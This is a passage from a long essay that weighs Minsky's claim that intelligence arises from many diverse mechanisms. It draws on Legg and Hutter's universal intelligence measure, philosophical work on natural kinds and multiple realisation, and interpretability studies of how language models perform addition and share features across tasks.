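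A bad reference machine could give this method badly wrong starting probabilities, but the method sees the next digit whatever it predicted, and discards the programs that got it wrong. For any sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its observations depend on its actions.

One could object that these machines are contrived and nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. Müller tried to define it by how easily machines can imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. But then somebody has to choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out.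 Requiring short programs may not exclude much anyway. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI follow a routine as long as AIXI expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. They calculate that this machine needs at most ten extra bits to run programs written for an ordinary machine.

Designers can also make the agent explore more. An agent called BayesExp eventually does well on average whichever machine its designers chose, but it has to try actions that it calculates are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. More exploration helps with AIXI's behaviour but doesn't fix the measure, because BayesExp's score would still depend on the weights.

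Legg and Hutter originally replied that the choice among simple machines would make little difference to the scores of very capable agents. That could still be true, because the 2015 results concern the worst possible choices of machine. But Legg and Hutter expected this and did not prove it, and it is least convincing for agents with different strengths.

### Minsky's praise for Solomonoff

Minsky saw the problem with the reference machine in 1961. In his survey of AI methods, he called Solomonoff's approach to induction the most promising available. He added that its predictions would be of interest only if somebody could show "some independence of the given computer", and that it wasn't yet clear what form such a result would take. Later theorems established that independence for prediction, but Leike and Hutter showed that it doesn't extend to action.

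In the same passage, Minsky wrote that no system of inductive inference can work well in all possible universes. This resembles the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no method beats any other when you average equally over all possible problems. Some critics have used the theorem against Legg and Hutter, who reply that they don't weight all environments equally. Minsky would probably have accepted that reply. He added that the problem becomes technical once you specify a collection of universes and a criterion of success, and Legg and Hutter specify both.

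Solomonoff was also a close friend of Minsky's. Grace Solomonoff (2026) writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that they met in 1952. She quotes Minsky as writing in 2010 that Solomonoff's early ideas about induction "completely replaced my older approach", which had been to look for ways to make neural networks learn.

Minsky's strongest praise came in the same year, the year after Solomonoff died. Hutter's web page *Algorithmic Information Theory* quotes him as calling algorithmic probability, the basis of Solomonoff's method, "the most important discovery since Gödel". He said everybody should learn about it and "spend the rest of their lives working on it". The quotation has several cuts and the page doesn't give the occasion, but it matches a panel at the World Science Festival in New York. Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician on the panel, told Mind Matters (2021) that Minsky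 had surprised him with a remark like this at the end. According to Chaitin, Minsky said that perfect prediction would need infinite computing power, but that he suspected there were good approximations and people should look for them.

Chaitin placed the event about a year before Minsky's death, which would make it 2015. He seems to have misremembered the year, because World Science Festival's *The Limits of Understanding* (2010) gives the date as 4 June 2010, and the festival's page for the recording lists the panellists he named. The gist of the remark is therefore fairly secure, but the exact wording comes from Hutter's shortened quotation.

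Minsky still held his older view. In *World Science Festival*, a report on the same evening, Barone describes him insisting that consciousness is a catch-all term for 26 distinct problems.

### Which of Minsky's claims is at stake?

Minsky could consistently hold both opinions because Solomonoff's theory sets a standard for good predictions but doesn't specify how a mind produces them. Similarly, the rules of arithmetic determine the right answer to a sum whether you use your fingers, a pencil or a calculator.

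AIXI is a single short formula with the highest possible score, and it shows that an agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't need many mechanisms. That makes it seem a stronger challenge to Minsky's diversity claim, but his claim is about minds that have limited time to answer. In 1961 he doubted only that one simple mechanism could produce an "efficient and general" problem solver, and AIXI is extremely inefficient.

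Such minds also live in a particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. Google's driving system, for example, would drive a car better than AIXI, although it would do worse at tasks unrelated to driving.

The diversity claim would be hard to defend if a single learning procedure that needs little computation came close to Solomonoff's standard on most tasks. The theory does not determine whether good approximations will use one method or many, so researchers have to find out by examining working systems, such as trained neural networks.

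Legg and Hutter haven't quite defined a single quantity. If they had, and "intelligence" meant that quantity, the word would name one thing, contrary to Minsky's view. They rejected a standard formula for valuing future rewards because it contained an adjustable parameter, and they wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions". But the reference machine in their own definition is also an adjustable parameter. Each choice of machine gives a definite quantity, but different choices can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

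Scientists could agree on one reference machine, much as they agreed on the length of a metre. This would give them a precise technical term, but it might not match what people mean by "intelligence". Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms from 2007.

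## Can intelligence be real if many mechanisms produce it?

Legg and Hutter's definition puts every mind on one scale without mentioning mechanisms. Whatever its faults, it shows that you can accept Minsky's diversity claim and still reject his naming claim. But people often treat the second as if it followed from the first. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Many unlike mechanisms produce the abilities that people call intelligent.
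2. A word names one real thing only if one mechanism lies behind it.
3. Therefore "intelligence" doesn't name one real thing.

The conclusion follows, but people usually leave out the second premise. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, points out that neuroscientists often rely on this premise but seldom state it.

One of Craver's examples is an argument the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran makes about a patient known as DF. Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain, and she can no longer recognise the shapes of objects by sight, but she can put a letter through a slot without error. Ramachandran inferred that separate systems handle recognising and reaching, and that the self is an illusion because "there is no single entity corresponding to it in the brain". Craver replies that the self could simply be the bundle of these capacities, just as a mouse is real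 even though it contains countless independent mechanisms.

So the second premise is false as stated, but the mouse example doesn't settle the matter for intelligence. Craver thinks an object can contain any number of mechanisms, whereas an activity such as remembering depends on the particular parts that explain it, so finding two separate sets of parts can be a good reason to split the activity in two. A mind is like a mouse in this respect, but intelligence is something minds have or show, so it is more like remembering.

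### One property, several mechanisms

Different mechanisms can produce the same property. A pigeon flaps its wings, an aeroplane has fixed wings and an engine, and a hot-air balloon floats because it is lighter than the air around it, but all three fly. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, when he argued that people and octopuses could both feel pain even though their nervous systems are very different.

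Temperature is another standard case. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. The molecules of a solid can only vibrate in place, so physicists use the average of their maximum kinetic energy. A plasma needs another account, and a vacuum can have a temperature even though it contains no molecules. Physicists don't conclude from these differences that temperature is unreal.

Temperature is useful because it lets us make predictions without knowing the mechanism. Heat flows from a hot body to a cold one whatever they are made of, so you can predict that a hot brick will cool in cold water without knowing anything about molecules. Flight supports fewer such predictions. The same aerodynamics explains how pigeons and aeroplanes fly, because both get lift from their wings, but it doesn't explain why balloons stay up.

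In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro used this kind of difference to attack multiple realisation in general. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so they don't have different mechanisms. If two things do work very differently, he argued, the laws that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Temperature seems to escape this dilemma, since the laws of heat are far from dull.

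Some descriptions of minds also support predictions, even though many mechanisms could fit them. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. If you know what he is trying to do, you can be almost certain that he will dial 1 again. You couldn't predict this from a list of his active neurons and muscles, because countless brain states could go with the same intention.

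"Intelligent" supports much vaguer predictions. If you hear that an octopus is intelligent, you might expect it to work out how to open a jar, but you wouldn't know which other problems it could solve. Defenders of the word need to find interesting generalisations about intelligence that hold across different mechanisms. The correlations behind *g* are interesting enough, but they are about differences between people.

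### Jade and memory

Sometimes a category splits when people learn more about it. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Suppose you test a hundred pieces of jade and they all happen to be jadeite. You learn a lot about jadeite, but you can't assume your results hold for nephrite. In 1992 Jaegwon Kim used jade to argue that a mental property with very different physical mechanisms is not a proper scientific kind, because what you learn about one case may not carry over to the next.

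Researchers divided memory into different kinds for a similar reason. In the 1950s a surgeon treated a man known as H.M. for life-threatening epilepsy by removing the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards H.M. couldn't retain new memories of facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded that declarative memory, for facts and events, has a different mechanism from procedural memory, for skills. This is good evidence for Minsky's view of the word "memory". H.M.'s IQ, if anything, rose after the operation, so the IQ test didn't detect his severe memory loss.

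However, damage that affects one part and spares another doesn't always justify splitting a category. You can lose one kidney and keep the other, but that doesn't mean there are two kinds of filtering. Separate failures don't always show separate mechanisms, either. Craver also mentions David Plaut's 1995 argument that damage can disrupt different categories of memory independently even when they share one neural network.

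H.M.'s case was convincing partly because the two kinds of memory also differ in other ways. You can learn a fact by hearing it once and then use it in conversation, but you learn to ride a bicycle by practising. Sea slugs have simple forms of the second kind, procedural memory. Psychologists had distinguished the two kinds before anyone studied H.M., and his case persuaded them that the distinction was also present in the brain.

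Scientists have kept normal colour vision as a single property, although its mechanisms differ between people. Aizawa and Gillett (2011), in *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, note that people with normal colour vision have slightly different light-sensitive pigments in their eyes, which affect how they match colours on a delicate test. Scientists treat these as individual differences within normal colour vision. They ignore some other variations, such as the speed of certain chemical reactions in the eye, because these don't affect which colours people can tell apart. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that psychologists split a property when doing so gives them a better psychological theory, and that a difference in mechanism is not enough by itself.

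The second premise should therefore be the weaker claim that different mechanisms are a reason to split a category when they affect what we use the category to explain or predict. Minsky's argument then needs more evidence that the mechanisms behind intelligence lead to differences in, say, how people learn or when they fail. He did offer some, such as his chart of methods, which covered the sorts of problems on which logic and statistical methods each fail.

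### Lumping and splitting for a purpose

What you need to explain or predict depends on your goals. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that human choices unavoidably help decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. If so, counting the mechanisms in the mind cannot alone settle how to divide it up.

Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, explain the problem with examples from medicine. Different chains of causes can lead to the same HIV infection with the same symptoms, while late syphilis can affect the body in several ways despite having the same original cause. An official trying to prevent a disease may group cases by how they began, while a doctor treating it may group them by what has gone wrong in the body.

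The number of mechanisms also depends on how closely you look. Described in enough detail, no two brains work the same way. But if "comparing the present state with a goal and reducing the difference" counts as one mechanism, it covers a thermostat as well as a person building a tower. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers exaggerate multiple realisation because they describe mental states loosely and brain states in great detail. This is a problem for the argument's first premise, because "many unlike mechanisms" isn't a definite claim until somebody says how much detail the descriptions should include.

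The best way to group mental abilities depends on the purpose, but it isn't a matter of taste, because people can be wrong about whether a grouping suits their purpose. A surgeon needs to know that a patient can lose language and keep spatial skills, so lumping them together would be dangerous. An employer choosing apprentices might do well enough with an overall score.

### Giving up the concept

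If no single mechanism produces intelligence, psychologists could stop using the word. In *Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Edouard Machery recommends that they drop the word "concept". Your concept of a dog might include an idea of a typical dog, memories of particular dogs and beliefs about what makes something a dog. Machery argues that these have little in common and that psychologists shouldn't look for one theory of them all. Paul Griffiths had already made a similar case about "emotion" in 1997. Sudden fright and lasting jealousy, for example, may be too different for a single theory to explain both.

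A psychologist who gave up "intelligence" would talk about working memory, planning or spatial reasoning instead. This approach keeps Minsky's naming and diversity claims and doesn't depend on the observer claim. Minsky did nearly the same, using the word as other people do but building no theory on it.

Machery's critics think he goes too far. Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, accepts that there are several kinds of concept but sees this as a reason for pluralism. Biologists, for example, still find "animal" useful although animals differ greatly. Löhr, in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, objects that Machery's conclusion depends on defining concepts as bodies of information that are stable across contexts. Defining intelligence as a single faculty in the head carries a similar danger. It is then easy to show that there may be no such thing, but many people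 who use the word never meant that.

The case for eliminating the concept of intelligence would be much weaker if a measure of intelligence predicted how well people, animals and machines would cope with new kinds of problems, even after researchers had accounted for all their separately measured abilities. Psychologists would then lose useful information by dropping the concept.

### A cluster held together by causes

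The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a category can be real without having an essence. Tigers usually have stripes, claws and four legs, but a three-legged tiger with no stripes is still a tiger. On Boyd's account, a natural kind is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some cause, which he called a homeostatic mechanism, keeps them together. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) defends this account for diseases, where the underlying problem in the body explains why the symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment go together.

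Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, tests this idea on intelligence. In his model, *g* holds together properties such as people's scores on different parts of an IQ test and the processes they use to solve the problems. Two people with the same IQ can have quite different strengths, and a low score can have different causes, such as a head injury or little schooling.

Serpico then argues against his own model. If *g* is not a cause, nothing holds the properties together, and they are only a set that psychologists chose. He compares looking for genes for general intelligence to looking for genes for "escape velocity from predators". You can rank animals by how fast they run away, but it makes more sense to look for genes that affect their legs or lungs. He concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a natural kind.

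This seems premature because, as Serpico himself notes, Boyd allowed several causes to hold a cluster together. If abilities help each other grow, as the mutualism theory proposes, they would form a cluster even if *g* caused nothing. That would fit Minsky's belief that the mechanisms in a mind interact. He could keep the diversity claim but would have to give up the naming claim, because "intelligence" would name the cluster.

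The account would be hard to defend if abilities varied together only because of something like general health, or if improving one ability never helped another. The attention training study, which found no reliable benefit to abilities the children hadn't practised, is slight evidence against it. Even if the account is right about people, whatever links human abilities might not exist in an octopus or a computer.

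Intelligence comes in degrees, which is another difficulty for calling it a natural kind. Serpico cites the psychologist Nick Haslam, who holds that natural kinds are categories, not dimensions. Everybody has some height, and it would be odd to ask whether height is a natural kind. But height and temperature are real, so intelligence could be real even if it isn't a natural kind.

### A loose family of uses

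Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that people use the word "game" for chess, football and a child bouncing a ball against a wall, although no single feature seems to make them all games. Some have winners and some need skill, and the similarities overlap like those between members of a family. "Intelligent" may be like this, since people apply it to a quick joke, a military plan and a tactful silence.

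Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that "intelligent" describes how somebody does something, not a hidden process that precedes the action. A clown's tumbles are clever because of the way he performs them. Ryle contrasted such skills with mere habits. *Correcting Ryle's Mistake* (Huffermann, 2024) draws on research into how people control their movements to argue that Ryle was wrong to think habits fall short of intelligent behaviour. Aaron Sloman's remark about consciousness, which Minsky quoted, also fits this approach.

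On this view the naming claim is true, but people can keep using the word as they always have. The diversity claim could be true or false. One weakness of the view is that almost any collection of things has overlapping similarities, so the idea of a family doesn't explain much by itself.

Researchers could test whether intelligent behaviours form only a loose family by showing people many examples of behaviour and asking which ones were intelligent. If one feature predicted nearly all the answers, the family would be less loose than it seems. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2012) proposes a short list of features that prompt these judgements, such as adapting to change and contributing to a goal. People are less impressed by behaviour that is obviously automatic or repetitive. This might explain some of the loss of respect that Minsky attributed to understanding.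 Somebody who reads a chess program's code may respect it less because the code looks repetitive, rather than because they now understand how it plays.

### A property of behaviour

Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, admits that he feels the "lure" of eliminating the concept, but tries to save it. He calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is often enough:

- general, so that it is appropriate in many different circumstances;
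- flexible, so that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, so that it makes sense given the goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, so that it changes appropriately in the light of experience.

He offers this as a working guide for researchers and expects borderline cases. Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo choose their moves rationally, but he doesn't count them as intelligent because each can do only one thing. He also doubts that calling bacteria slightly intelligent is useful, since the broader term "cognitive" may already cover what they do.

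Coelho Mollo thinks a good account of intelligence shouldn't favour any mechanism in advance, and he suspects there are many. Something like an internal map may be enough for an animal to find its way around, while a wider range of tasks may require representations that combine more like words in a sentence. He can therefore accept the diversity claim and still hold that "intelligence" refers to a recognisable pattern of behaviour. His account conflicts with the observer claim, at least as Minsky worded it in 1986, because a system's behaviour doesn't change when somebody works out what produces it.

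It also helps explain why a student who learns calculus deserves credit that Minsky denied to beavers, although neither found the solution alone. Learning matters under Coelho Mollo's fourth condition, and the student has changed her behaviour in response to experience. A beaver that built every dam the same way, whatever happened to the last one, would not have done so.

Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table, could pass for intelligent on this account. Coelho Mollo answers that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a working guide to intelligence may fail in contrived cases. This answer is reasonable if you study crows or robots, but less so if you want to know what intelligence is. It is also hard to explain behaviour by a pattern in that same behaviour. Saying a crow solved a puzzle because it is intelligent is a bit like saying a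 glass broke because it was fragile. You learn that other knocks would probably have broken the glass too, but not why.

The best evidence against Coelho Mollo's account would be that his four features don't correlate. If an animal's or machine's flexibility didn't help predict how general or adaptive it was, researchers would do better to report the features separately. Even if the features do correlate, he gives no rule for combining them into a single amount of intelligence. If a crow were more flexible than a rat but less adaptive, both could be intelligent without there being a fact about which was more intelligent.

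## What trained neural networks show about one mechanism or many

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, change any of them and see what happens. Nobody can do that with a living brain, so trained networks are useful for testing Minsky's diversity claim. Researchers can also use them to test two forecasts he made in 1961.

Minsky thought it "safe to say" that all simple, unitary ideas about how to build an intelligent machine would fail, rather sharply, at some modest level of difficulty. Researchers at the time wanted to see how far a neural network could get if it started with very little structure. Minsky expected that such networks would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs at solving problems, although they might make useful components.

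Minsky's example of a simple mechanism was hill-climbing. A machine has some adjustable numbers and a measure of its success. It tries a small change to each number, measures which changes help, and takes a small step in that direction. Minsky liked that the work of finding the direction grows only in proportion to how many numbers there are. But he thought that on really hard problems a small change usually makes either no difference or a huge one, so a machine that takes small steps wanders and learns nothing.

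Minsky also worried about how to assign credit for success. If a program wins a chess game after making a million decisions, it is hard to tell which of them helped. Friedberg wrote an early program that was meant to learn programming by giving credit to individual instructions. Minsky reported that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance should have.

Modern networks learn by a form of hill-climbing anyway. Engineers train a language model by having it predict the next word of a text, then adjusting billions of numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. An algorithm called backpropagation offers a workable answer to the credit problem by calculating how a small change in each number would affect the error. Small steps also produce measurable progress, such as raising the probability of the right word from 1% to 2%. Minsky had agreed with Allen Newell that the result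 of a whole game gives a machine too little information to learn from, but a language model gets a correction at every word.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, thinks AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge into programs. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing computer power always work better in the end. Most computer chess researchers had wanted programs that used human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think" helps at first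 but eventually holds progress back.

Not all of Sutton's examples relied on general methods alone. The chess machine's designers, for instance, also built in a good deal of chess knowledge. Sutton also recommends two general methods, search and learning, rather than one. But the record since 2019 supports him. By late 2026, large language models could translate, write working software and prove new theorems, and their makers had trained them with a few general procedures, mainly predicting text and then reinforcing good answers.

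In the second lesson of his essay, Sutton agrees with Minsky that minds are complex. He calls their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. But Minsky wanted researchers to design much of this complexity, while Sutton wants them to build only the methods that can find it.

### Which claims failed?

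Minsky's forecast about networks was wrong, though in his defence, today's networks have more structure than those of 1961. In 1990 he complained that networks lacked the architecture for adequate short-term memories, and language models now have "attention" layers, which let them draw on any earlier word in the text. But attention is one general-purpose addition, and nobody designs one part of the network for French and another for algebra.

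Minsky's forecast about simple, unitary designs also failed, at least as a claim about how to produce a capable machine. But he also expected that only schemes that actively break a problem into a sequence of goals would extend smoothly to harder problems. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, do something like this. Minsky may have been right that hard problems require planning, but wrong that a designer has to supply it. His 1990 claim that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well" has also turned out to be wrong.

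None of this refutes the diversity claim. Abilities that come from one training procedure may still work in quite different ways, as Papert's argument about tigers implied, so researchers have to look inside the network to see whether they do.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because they often have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. They traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check that the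 answer changed as they expected.

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other path deals only with last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Combining the results of the two paths gives 95.

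Neither path could produce the exact sum alone. The last digit leaves 85, 95 and 105 all possible, and the rough path's estimate of 92 is off by three. Combining them gives the exact sum because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. On this account, the rough path only has to be right to within about five. If it had put the sum near 89, the model would have answered 85, which is wrong by ten.

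These two mechanisms are different in Minsky's sense, since one estimates and the other looks up an answer. They also contradict his 1990 claim that the uniform structure of networks made them "virtually unable to do more than one thing at a time".

Minsky's account of distance judgement was slightly different, because each of those methods could give an answer by itself. A better match is how Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path did affect the answer.

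When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added the numbers, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. It had learned to give explanations from text that people wrote, but learned to add in some other way. This fits Minsky's view that minds have little access to their own workings.

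### A bag of heuristics or a clock?

Two other groups studied how smaller models do arithmetic and seem to disagree. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified as the arithmetic circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Only about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers mattered much.

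Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responded to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even. For a problem like 226 − 68, many such rules each slightly raise the probability of the right answer, 158, and together they make it the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". They used an automatic procedure to match 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

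They then disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on the problems that rule covered, more than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. This is very close to Minsky's picture of many imperfect methods that back each other up. He had also talked about bags of tricks.

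Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something much tidier in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, these models represent a number *a* by its size and by its position on four circular dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each dial with period T contributes two quantities:

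cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, as if turning the hands of a clock. On the dial of ten, each step is 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and one ending in 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the dial of a hundred, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

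The large dial could give the whole answer if it were perfectly accurate. But a small error in its angle would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The dial of ten helps prevent this because its positions are further apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea by replacing the model's own representation of a number with one calculated from their formula. In GPT-J, this had about 86% of the effect of putting the real representation back. The formula worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. They also couldn't find the step where the model combines the two angles, and they say the clock may be "one method of an ensemble".

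The disagreement can't come only from a difference between models, since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They may have described much the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a heuristic, but it also tracks a number's position in a cycle of two. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 tracks approximate size. *Close enough?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that some components of a language model approximate the size of an answer while others handle the repeating patterns. That finding fits both accounts, as well as what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Haiku.

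Here too, the number of mechanisms depends partly on the level of description. At the level of geometry, the models use one method, but at the level of neurons they use hundreds of small rules, many of which fail on some of the problems they should cover. The choice of description isn't arbitrary, because a clock should work equally well for every pair of numbers. These models make mistakes, and predicting them requires the neuron-level description.

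### The same parts in different tasks

A model can use several mechanisms for one task and still reuse one of them in other tasks. Haiku's feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one table of astronomical measurements, the model predicted that an observation that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45, because the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. In a list of references, the feature helped the model work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

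Two studies suggest that a network can reuse one mechanism for arithmetic across different kinds of problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in symbols, in computer code and in word problems. As the comparison included more neurons, the overlap peaked and then declined. A large pool of general-purpose neurons should have made the overlap keep growing, so the result suggests that a compact set does the arithmetic in all three. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a small model trained on arithmetic puzzles did its addition in one circuit and reused that circuit when the addition was part of a longer problem.

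Haiku also uses some of the same parts for different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. They could also change one part of the task at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They could change "small" to "hot", or French to Chinese, in the same way.

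The sharing was incomplete. Only 10 of the 27 features substantially influenced the answer in all three languages, and swapping in the synonym features worked only at several times their normal strength. The network's first and last layers were also much more language-specific than its middle layers.

This counts against the strongest version of the diversity claim, in which each ability has its own machinery. It counts less against Minsky's view, because his Builder used the same Move agent to fetch a block and to put it on the tower. It also gives little support to the idea of one general mechanism, because a part that adds digits is useful in many places but doesn't help with tasks such as rhyming.

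In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but they must give a single verdict. Queloz and Beckmann argue that several combinations of mechanisms may each be enough for a task, and that none of them may be necessary. If so, we can't infer as much from a language model's successes as we can from a person's. A person who can explain how to carry the 1 can usually do it, but Haiku explained the method without using it.

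Queloz and Beckmann mention Minsky's theory as a reason to think that human minds are divided too. They reply that people's abilities go together reliably enough for us to treat a person as a unit. Their argument goes against Minsky's lack of interest in defining words like "understand". A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis needs a way to tell a sound method from a lucky shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann want to keep the word "understand" and define it by whether a reliable mechanism controls the answer. This would make the word more precise without assuming that understanding happens in one place.

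### One learning rule, one architecture, one mechanism

People who say that a language model is "just one network" may mean that it has one learning rule, one architecture, or one mechanism. A learning rule is a procedure for changing the numbers in a network. An architecture is the plan of connections that engineers choose before training. A mechanism is what the trained network does to get from a question to an answer. A network can have one learning rule and one architecture but many mechanisms.

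Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention earlier work on very small networks that learned to add numbers on a single dial. Some learned the clock method, and others learned a method called the "pizza".

Conversely, networks with similar representations need not work in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found repeating patterns in how many kinds of language models represent numbers. But only some of the models arranged numbers so that a simple calculation could sort them into the right groups. Whether they did depended on the training data, the architecture, how the model split text into pieces, and the algorithm that adjusted its weights. In models that learned only addition, how the text was split determined whether the repeating patterns appeared at all.

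Minsky's diversity claim is about mechanisms, and Sutton's lesson is mainly about learning rules. Both could be right about the same machine.

### What the methods could miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they explained only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model doesn't replace the attention layers, so in the example of opposites they couldn't see how the features for "opposite" led to those for "large". Their results show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

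The methods may also affect how many mechanisms researchers find. Researchers who split a network into 30 million features will probably describe its work as a collection of small parts, while those who fit a helix to it will describe as much as they can with a helix. Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people could recognise, which they acknowledge builds in a human bias. The number of features or heuristics in a model is therefore a poor estimate of how many mechanisms it has. Experiments that disable or swap a part are better evidence, because the model's answers could have stayed the same.

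Addition may also be unusual, so models may not plan a piece of software the way they add 36 and 59. Most of these results come from short sums in small or older models that treat a number like 226 as a single unit. A model that reads one digit at a time would need some way to combine the digits, and a much larger model might have learned a cleaner method.

### Is a language model a society of mind?

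Minsky's agents are simple, do different jobs, and switch each other on and off. Some findings about trained networks fit this description well. In Haiku, a group of features that leads to replies like "I apologize, but I cannot find..." is active by default whenever somebody asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group, so Haiku answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan's sport but apologizes when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

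This mechanism works a lot like one of Minsky's critics, the parts of a mind that each recognise one kind of trouble. Detecting a familiar name takes very little intelligence, which is why the mechanism can go wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it recognised his name and gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Features for known names and answers were weakly active, which seems to have been enough to suppress the apology.

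Some AI systems have many parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each piece of text. This saves computation because most of the network is idle at any moment. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, uses this design.

The router resembles one of Minsky's selectors in that it chooses which parts of the system to use. But it chooses again for every word or part of a word, whereas Minsky's selectors switch on a whole way of thinking when the present one fails. The experts are less like his agents, because they typically have identical structures, learn by the same rule and start with no assigned subject. Researchers would have to look inside the experts to find out whether they work in different ways, since the name "expert" doesn't establish that they do.

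Teams of AI agents are even less like Minsky's society. In such a team, several language models exchange messages. One might write a program while another looks for mistakes. Each model is already a capable system, but Minsky required that no agent be intelligent. A team may solve problems that one model can't, but studying how the team works doesn't show how a single model thinks.

Minsky's argument for diversity is still of some use for teams, because extra members help most if they fail for different reasons. Eight copies of one model had the same training, so they are likely to share many blind spots, and giving them different job titles may not change that much.

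### Voices in reasoning models

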